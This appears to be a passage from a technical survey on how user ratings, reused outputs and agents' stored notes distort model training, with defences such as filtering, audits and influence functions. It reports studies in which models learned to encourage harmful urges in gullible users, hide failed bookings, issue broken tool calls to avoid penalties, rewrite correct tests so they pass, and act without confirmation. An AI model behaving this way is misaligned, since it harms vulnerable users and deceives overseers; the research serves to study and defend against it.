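In each round, the current model held conversations with simulated users. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained the model on these with KTO and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different opening situations so that the model could not succeed by memorising particular conversations.

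| Environment | Situation | Behaviour that training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encouraging the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | The assistant's booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claiming success, or talking the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leaving out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
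| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This is surprising because the method had no special way of seeking out new behaviour. It could reinforce only what the model produced, which at first was almost harmless. A reply that was slightly more lenient about drinking than the others got a slightly better rating, and the next round started with a model slightly more likely to give such replies.

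The behaviour also appeared in other models and with another training method. Three Gemma-2 models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too. Training a model to imitate the best-rated conversations and ignoring the worst gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the failed bookings, since nobody can see the error, but not for therapy-talk, where many people would value honest advice. The team therefore split the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly. The other users, described as independent, preferred sound advice.

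Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their profiles and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable group shrank.

A simple calculation explains why training favours this split. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given what the model can tell about them. Suppose a harmful reply gains a rating points with gameable users and loses b points with others. It raises the expected rating if

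q > b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, encouraging a user raises the model's expected rating only when q, the chance that the user approves, exceeds 50%. A model that encouraged everyone would lose rating points, because only 2% of users would approve. But q can be far above 50% for a user whose profile describes them as gullible, so a model earns the highest total rating by encouraging only the users who are likely to approve.

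Selecting conversations by rating may also have magnified the gameable users' influence. The algorithm Williams and colleagues describe uses the best-rated 6.25% of conversations as positive training examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of those examples. Voluntary ratings in a real product could have a similar effect if delighted users leave ratings more often than satisfied ones.

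Further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, tested what kind of clue the model needed:

- When the only difference in the profiles was a liking for red or blue, the model learned to harm users who liked red, and did so faster than with the descriptions of gullibility.
- When there was no profile and the opening messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but had no trouble over two.
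- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The last result shows that users who had not rewarded the behaviour could also receive it. The measured rates probably understate the harm in these follow-up tests. On milder topics, such as overspending, the model used to rate harmfulness counted encouragement as harmful only if it had information that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this capped the measurable rate at about 85%. On the most dangerous topics, the measurable rate reached 100%.

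The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a type of person instead of a secret word. The model learned to respond to this trigger because the ratings rewarded it for doing so, without any attacker choosing the trigger.

### What safety data and filtering achieved

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of safety judgements converted into positive and negative examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. A likely reason is that the safety examples contained few people like the gameable users, so they did not contradict what the model was learning about those users. The same imbalance lets a few false preferences change a model's behaviour when the honest data concerns other subjects.

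Filtering seemed more promising. The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, regardless of the user's rating. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and combining versions did not add their benefits together.

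The filter failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. The conversations that passed were borderline but individually acceptable. Ratings could still favour the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, and the model seems to have extended that preference to replies the filter would have rejected. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot detect a consistent bias across the conversations it accepts.

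In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter often failed to detect the harm. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users might never recognize this nudge, whereas they would eventually have discovered the lie about their booking. The filter often missed such nudges even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions explicitly listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

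### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Even the models trained only with gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

The content of the tests explains much of this. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes with a note that the user believes a certain answer. In the other, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user claims to like or dislike. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. None of these tests resembles a conversation with a lonely person who treats the chatbot as an authority, so they did not trigger the behaviour the model had learned to use with such people.

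The harmful habits learned in training carried over to other settings where similar behaviour would earn good ratings. For example, a model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings in the booking environment. The habits did not carry over to the public tests.

Safety training lowered the models' measured sycophancy and toxicity but left their harmful behaviour in therapy-talk largely unchanged. This made the scores more misleading, because a developer who compared them would have judged the training a success.

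The researchers found that another language model could recognize the cruder harms when it read conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has such conversations, so outsiders relying on public tests would be at a disadvantage. Finding a behaviour that affects very few users also requires a suitable way to sample them.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a dependable check either. The team asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. Although training had never involved written reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a reviewer looking for open ill intent would usually have found none. In one example, it reasoned that a restaurant owner recovering from addiction needed methamphetamine to keep his job.

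### From simulated users to real ones

The experiments show that the loop can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would in a product. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. Their booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice scenario had good experiences after taking harmful actions, which the team calls unrealistic. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas users of Meta's chatbot rarely react with a heart.

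Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The models were small and far less capable than current ones. More capable models might detect subtler clues about users, but their safety training might also be harder to undo, and the experiments do not show which would matter more.

The researchers answer that only a small minority of real users has to resemble the gameable ones. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, which gives some support for a figure of that size. But people prone to delusions don't necessarily reward harmful advice, and many may never rate anything.

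Han and colleagues at Meta tested the effect on real people. Their model became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions, but it did not start encouraging theft. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These uses overlap with the personal subjects, such as relationships and lifestyle, in which Sharma and colleagues found the most conversations that could mislead users or take decisions away from them.

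Meta's mild result is only partly reassuring. The team also trained for helpfulness and safety, which probably limited the drift, and it tested each version after a single training run rather than after months of repeated training on feedback. The published results are averages over all users or over types of use, so a behaviour that appeared only with a few vulnerable people would barely affect them.

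Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The reward model also predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in users' reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which versions to release, alongside checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. They warn that using the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. Better prediction doesn't solve the problem seen with GPT-4o, because users did like the new model in the test and the company released it for that reason.

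Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more conventional reward model favours the same answers users do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. Picking from more answers changed the share of problematic choices little. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grading was noisy. Still, the result suggests that such a reward model does not strongly encourage this behaviour, but would do little to prevent it if a developer added a ratings signal that encouraged it.

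Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with new model releases. It also continued over several months, and vulnerable users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot or more likely to leave ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations because the model and the people rating it were changing at the same time.

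## How a model's own outputs distort its later training

A model's own outputs can cause distortions to grow in a feedback loop, even if no one gives a bad rating. The model's behaviour helps determine which interactions get a score, and its answers can become text that later models learn to imitate. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can also write notes that change what it does in later sessions, even if its weights stay the same.

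### How Composer avoided low scores

Cursor's Composer issues tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first left examples with malformed calls, which the software cannot run, out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

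Training can strengthen an action it never scores, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. When a valid attempt fails, training makes such attempts less likely, and the lost probability goes to everything else the model might do, including a broken call.

Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a valid attempt succeeds with probability p. Its expected reward is

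p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A discarded example contributes 0. If the chance of success, p, is below 50%, a valid attempt has a negative expected reward, so training favours the broken call on tasks where the model usually fails. This difference in reward is enough to explain the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, so a valid attempt with any chance of success would have a higher expected reward.

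Discarding failures also makes the training statistics misleading. Imagine 60 easy tasks, on which the model succeeds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. If it attempts them all, it completes 62 of 100. If it issues a broken call on every hard task, it completes only 54, but the success rate in the remaining data rises from 62% to 90%. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem. In this illustration, the number of discarded examples would reveal it by rising from 0 to 40.

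In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower the reward, while asking a question avoided that risk because it involved no code. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function that Jackson and colleagues do not specify, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

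Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, its code-completion model, also gives 0 for doing nothing. This is harmless in Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. In Composer, a zero for inaction would be a loophole, because a user who asks for a change and receives another question still doesn't have the change.

### Whether live users expose cheating

Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with.

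The two Composer cases support this argument only in part. Cursor found and fixed both problems, but it caught the clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through user complaints. The broken calls kept some of the interactions in which users had most reason to be unhappy out of the training data, and users' dissatisfaction can correct a model only if it affects the reward.

Users also cannot object to a fault they don't see. In a study by Williams and colleagues, simulated customers rewarded an assistant that hid failed bookings, and coding agents can hide faults in a similar way. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a program with a broken safeguard that they could not edit, and a correct test that failed because of the fault. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the problem. Agents that carried notes from earlier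 repair jobs sometimes rewrote the test so that it passed. In one case, the new test accepted a program that gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

These agents worked in a simulation and were not trained on anyone's reactions. But a real user who saw every test pass would have good reason to keep the change, and training that rewards kept edits would reinforce it.

A similar problem arises when a fault becomes apparent only after the feedback has been collected. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. One of the faulty programs in Liang and colleagues' tests returned a retention period of 0 days for certain records, instead of the 3,650 days its documentation called for. Users might not notice such a fault until they needed a record that no longer existed. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks,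 because users will judge a complete result. That should expose more of the faults that users can recognise, but not those hidden in work that appears finished.

Live users are good at catching failures that annoy them immediately, such as endless questions. If a developer fixes only the exploits that users complain about, the remaining exploits will tend to be ones users cannot detect.

### OpenAI's goblins

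OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit through several generations of the company's models. The habit shows how a reward can affect behaviour well beyond the setting it was meant for.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The frequency did not seem alarming at the time, and there had been no drop in test scores or jump in training measurements.

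Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why mentions kept rising from one model to the next.

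OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying the habit. It used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. The team checked whether outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received different rewards from those without either word. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks earn higher rewards and some invite more talk of creatures, and these differences could create a false link between the words and the reward.

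The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for giving higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the words went with a higher score, but it does not show how much higher. An output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Scoring the same output with and without the goblin would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not describe such a test. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because the reward favoured outputs that contained them.

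### Why the habit spread to other settings

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI tracked outputs over the course of training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative amount with and without those instructions.

Equal relative growth in mentions across Nerdy and other responses suggests that training changed something common to all the model's responses, since a change only in how the model followed the Nerdy instructions would not produce this pattern. For example, suppose mentions rise from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses and from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others. The second rise is tiny in percentage points, but both add about 1.1 to the log-odds.

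In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines how far a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to show one of four behaviours, including saying "Goblin" in answers to unrelated questions. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested every model under its own training prompt and under the others.

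Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other instructions. If the training prompt calls up a persona close to the default, training changes what the two have in common, and the habit spreads. The habit mostly stays with the prompted character when that character is very different from the default.

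To test this, before any fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts for each prompt and measured each average's distance from the default prompt's average. The greater the distance, the more the habit was later confined to the prompt used in training, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama.

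An intervention gives stronger evidence than the correlations. The team first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did under the default prompt, then taught it a new habit under the playful prompt. The gap between the habit's rate under the training prompt and its average rate under other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy and disappeared for reward hacking, but fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins.

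This result matters for models that developers update repeatedly, because earlier training can determine how widely a later habit spreads, even if that training never rewarded the habit. However, the goblin experiment used supervised examples rather than reinforcement learning, and the team did not test OpenAI's models. The experiment offers a plausible explanation of what happened in ChatGPT but does not confirm it.

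The researchers also tried to confine habits with a KL penalty meant to preserve a chosen persona while training changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. This penalty differs from an ordinary KL penalty in targeting the part of the model through which the researchers think a habit spreads.

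### How outputs become training data for the next model

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for the next model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how this reuse created a feedback loop that increased its models' mentions of goblins. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often during training, some of those outputs went into the fine-tuning data, and a model trained on that data mentioned them even more readily.

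A simple calculation shows when such a loop grows. Let p be the share of the current model's outputs that contain the tic, and p₀ its share in text from other sources. Suppose a fraction m of the next model's fine-tuning examples are outputs of the current one, and that selection by reward makes the tic k times as common among them as in the current model's outputs overall. If the next model reproduces the rate in its fine-tuning data, that rate is

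m × k × p + (1 − m) × p₀

While the tic is rare, its share keeps growing if m × k is greater than 1. If half the examples come from the current model (m = 0.5) and k = 1.5, the share levels off at twice p₀. If k = 3 instead, the share rises by at least half in every generation. These values of m and k are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

The formula also shows why removing the reward may not be enough. Without the reward, k falls to 1, but the outputs already in circulation still contain the tic. If model outputs make up half of each new dataset, the excess halves with each generation, so it takes several generations to fade.

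OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one version of the model, dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples with the two words. Further investigation found the same pattern with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

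OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid these creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction. An instruction like this may suppress a habit without removing it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then explicitly instructed it to refuse them. The instruction lowered acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same instruction.

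The goblin habit came from a reward designed by OpenAI's own staff, not from user ratings, so the case is not evidence that ratings contain a bias this strong or would produce the same result. It does show how a slight error in a reward, whatever its cause, can affect a model. The habit spread to settings where the reward did not apply and persisted in a model released after the personality was gone. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings could start the same process, because training uses its scores in the same way.

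OpenAI has not measured how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused outputs. Training a copy of the model on filtered data would help measure this. Mentions of goblins were unusually easy to trace because a team can search for the word. A filter for flattery or overconfidence would have to judge the meaning of each example, since no single word identifies either one.

### Lessons that agents store outside their weights

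Agents increasingly keep a record of past work. An agent may save facts about a user in a memory file, or save a procedure it can reuse, called a skill, and then read the relevant entries before a new task. As entries build up, the agent's behaviour can change even though the model's weights do not, so comparing checkpoints would not reveal the change.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that even without an attacker, a process for choosing updates can keep unsafe ones if it leaves out the relevant constraints. A procedure may be useful and safe for the task that produced it but dangerous for another.

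Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with seven language models. The agents first gained experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or handling household objects in a simulation. In one set-up, the researchers extracted reusable procedures from these tasks in advance. In another, the agent wrote down lessons after each task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of those tasks that an agent carried out. The table shows the rates before and after the agents were given the procedures extracted in advance.

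| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Wider web safety test | Hazardous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
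| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Some of the individual differences are small. Claude's increase on the browser test was six tasks out of 100, which could be due to chance. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, and that is unlikely to be chance.

The researchers also tested whether the longer prompts caused the increase. They replaced the stored lessons with extra text of the same length in the agent's general instructions. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was 51% with lessons written during earlier tasks and 38% with the replacement text, close to the original 37%. The content of the lessons therefore mattered more than their length.

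The team examined cases in which a stored lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that most of the lessons described how to get a task done. An agent learns to proceed from successful harmless tasks, because proceeding was right in all of them, and it sees few examples of when to stop. Giving the agent more lessons at a time made its behaviour less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

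The evidence for slow accumulation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In most runs, the attack success rate rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on the wider web test rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or about 20 of the test's 657 cases. The rate stayed above its starting level but did not climb steeply.

Adding memories of refusals limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but it also made the agent fail more of the harmless tasks, apparently because the agent refused too often.

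### Harmful defaults from ordinary conversations

A personal assistant can acquire risky defaults from chats as well as tasks. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps long-term memory and instructions in files. They wrote 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, half in English and half in Chinese, on subjects such as scheduling and workflow. Each conversation also had four versions with a single planted instruction, for a total of 350 conversations.

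After each conversation, a set of rules scanned the changes to the assistant's files for text that weakened the need for the user's permission, widened the use of tools or encouraged the assistant to act without checks. Each of these three received a severity from 0 to 3, and their average counted three times as much in an important file as in a minor one. A single important file with the highest severity in all three would score 9.

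| Model running OpenClaw | Score after a routine chat | Highest score with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |

The routine chats scored nearly as high as the planted instructions. But in the example that the researchers print in full, the user repeatedly tells the assistant to handle small actions directly and to make this its default, so much of the score reflects an assistant recording what its user asked for. Scores were lower, though not negligible, when the researchers built 50 conversations from real chats in public datasets.

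The score also measures text in files, not harmful actions. Seven annotators judged 40 of the file changes, and the score flagged 86.7% of those most annotators considered risky, along with many that people considered minor. Because the researchers reset the files after every conversation, the results show how much one long chat can change an assistant but not what happens over weeks of use.

Liang and colleagues tested what agents do with such notes. A simulated user asked for low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note and took it into new, simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending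 on the type of task. Notes from coding chores had about as much effect in everyday tasks as in coding.

Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes, as 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. For example, a request to skip confirmation during one clean-up became a general rule against asking for confirmation. But the same two models also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when given the original conversation instead of a note, so more accurate notes would reduce the problem without solving it.

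Requests for emotional support had a similar effect. Given notes from a conversation in which the user had shared a painful event and asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Complaints about uncritical feedback had the opposite effect on the models, and Opus 4.7 then found nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

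The notes that led agents to rewrite correct tests also came from legitimate work. In ten sessions, the agent updated outdated tests for programs that were correct, and it often recorded a rule to change the test whenever it disagreed with the program. The team then tested the notes' effect on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. The experiments do not establish why the notes affected Fable 5 so much less.

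The notes probably had more influence in these tests than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers loaded each note automatically and chose new tasks it didn't suit. A working assistant would have many notes and might not retrieve the harmful one.

Attackers can also poison an agent's memory or skills, and Xu and colleagues cite several studies of this. Their defence, StateGuard, has other language models review each change to the assistant's files and undo the risky ones. Its strictest version reduced average harm scores from 4.35–6.42 to 0.14 or less and cost under half a cent per conversation, but it also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of rejecting them.

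The near-zero scores overstate how well this protects users. The strict reviewers looked for the same three kinds of risky text that the score measures, and nobody tested whether the assistant then behaved more safely. Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so reviewing the text alone will miss some harmful notes.

Users and developers can read and delete the notes in a model's memory, which is an advantage over weights. But if a company trains on conversations in which the notes influenced the answers, the model might learn the habit itself, and deleting the notes would no longer remove it. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

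## Finding manipulated feedback before training

Feedback is easier to manage before training, when a developer can inspect, hold back or discard individual records. Once training has built a habit into the model's weights, the developer cannot simply delete it. Williams and colleagues used a language model to read each conversation and remove harmful ones, but a consistent bias survived in conversations that each looked acceptable on their own. Other checks use information that a single conversation does not contain, such as who else rated the same subject.

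| Check | Input | What it computes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Account, subject and time of each rating | Whether one account, subject or period supplies far more ratings than usual | Bulk rating by a few accounts, sudden campaigns | Biases that many honest users share |
| Trusted-rater audit | A sample of records, which people the developer trusts judge again | The rate of agreement, overall and by account or subject | Careless or hostile accounts, widespread bias | Rare false records, mistakes that the trusted raters also make |
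| Prompt check | The prompt and the rated answer | How much more likely the prompt made that answer | Ratings of answers that the user dictated | False ratings of answers that the model gave unprompted |
| Influence estimate | A trained model, its training records and some test questions | How each record changes the answers to those questions | Records that teach a behaviour covered by the questions | Behaviours that no question covers |

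### Accounts, subjects and timing

The simplest check is to count the ratings on each subject. Suppose a subject averages two ratings a week. If ratings arrive independently, it will get ten or more in only about one week in 21,500, so a week with ten is worth investigating. But a developer who tracks 100,000 such subjects would still get about five of these alarms a week by chance, and news events would cause many more.

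Counting ratings by both account and subject narrows the search. The poisoned ratings in Hilel and colleagues' experiments included praise for claims about invented animals. In a real product, one account might have supplied every rating on such an animal. Two hundred ratings are hard to notice in a dataset of a million, but easier to find in a list of subjects whose ratings come mostly from one account. That list would also include obscure subjects that honest specialists ask about. Hilel and colleagues generated their ratings with a script, so their experiments cannot show how well this check would distinguish attackers from specialists.

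The best evidence that account checks work comes from email, where Ramachandran and colleagues' method for finding hijacked accounts had a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million honest users would wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

Counting does not help detect bias from a habit that millions of unconnected people share, such as putting a heart on a goodbye. To find this bias, the developer needs to know what a good rating would have been.

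### Audits by trusted raters

In an audit, trusted raters judge a sample of the rated answers again, and the developer measures how often their ratings agree with the users'. Audits detect common biases well but rare ones poorly. Suppose trusted raters agree with honest users 72% of the time, and 0.5% of user ratings are false. A random sample of 1,000 ratings would then contain about five false ratings and roughly 280 honest ones that the trusted raters disagree with. The false ratings would lower the agreement rate by less than half a percentage point, while chance alone can move it by almost three points either way.

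Sampling by account or subject gives a clearer result. If auditors check 20 ratings from one account and agree with only five, the account is very suspicious, because they would agree with so few from an honest user with a 72% agreement rate less than once in 50,000 audits. The developer still has to choose which accounts to audit, and the counts described above can help.

Trusted raters can also make the same mistakes as users. If they too prefer long or flattering answers, their ratings will agree with the biased feedback and the audit will miss the bias.

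### Prompts that dictate the answer

A user can get the model to give an unusual answer by including it in the prompt, and then rate it highly. A developer can test for this by removing that part of the prompt and measuring how likely the model is to give the same answer to the question alone. If the answer has a probability of 50% with the full prompt and 1% with the question alone, the added text made it 50 times as likely. The rating is then weak evidence of how the model should answer other people. Pathmanathan and colleagues also recommend checking prompts for tampering when collecting preferences, because their attack needed far more poisoned data when they left the prompts unchanged.

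Honest users also write many prompts that dictate the answer. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for a translation determines nearly all of the reply, and a novelist may want the model to describe an animal that does not exist. Discarding all ratings of replies to such prompts would remove useful feedback on translation and fiction. A more careful rule would use these ratings to train the model to follow instructions but exclude them from training on factual questions, although sorting prompts automatically will produce some errors.

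### Estimating what a record would teach

Influence estimation measures a record's effect on the model, whereas the checks so far look for suspicious circumstances. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which applies the method to toxic text, defines a record's influence as the change in the likelihood of a particular answer when the record gets slightly more weight in training. A record is suspect if training on it raises the probability of an unwanted answer to a question that is not in the training data.

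For example, a very small reward model scores replies on two features, whether they name a certain brand and whether they are clear. The held-out question has two possible answers, an unwanted one that names the brand and is unclear, and a good one that is clear and names no brand. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. One small training step on a record then adds 0.1 to the weight of each feature that the preferred reply has and the rejected reply lacks.

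| Record used for the training step | New weights (brand, clarity) | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply names the brand, both replies are clear | 0.1, 0 | 52.5% |
| Preferred reply is clearer, neither names the brand | 0, 0.1 | 47.5% |
| Preferred reply names the brand and is clearer | 0.1, 0.1 | 50% |

Only the record in the top row counts as suspect. Training on the record in the bottom row strengthens the same preference for the brand, but it also strengthens a preference for clarity, which cancels the effect on this question. If both answers to the held-out question had been equally clear, that record would also have raised the unwanted answer to 52.5%. The choice of questions therefore determines which records the method can find.

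A real model has billions of weights, and the other records in the dataset resist some changes more than others. The full influence function takes this into account:

influence of a record on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here f is the quantity the developer cares about, such as the model's error on a set of trusted comparisons. ∇f is the slope of f with respect to the weights, ∇ℓ is the slope of the record's training loss, and H is the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the estimated effect in directions where the other records tightly constrain the weights. When f is an error, a positive influence means the record makes the model worse.

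The calculation requires a model already trained on the suspect records. So a developer would train a trial reward model on them, use it to score the records, remove or correct the worst ones, and retrain the reward model before the policy learns from any of them.

### Detection results and cost

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour more sycophantic replies in another. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the altered data and estimated how much each comparison influenced the model's error on a trusted set. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which annotators had preferred the shorter reply, and the one for sycophancy contained 171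 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic reply.

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reversed record scores as more suspicious than an honest one | 80% | 71% |
| Same, for the best simpler statistical method | 62% | 59% |
| Honest records flagged at the setting that catches 80% of reversed ones | 34% | 51% |
| Reversed records as a share of everything flagged at that setting | 14% | 6% |

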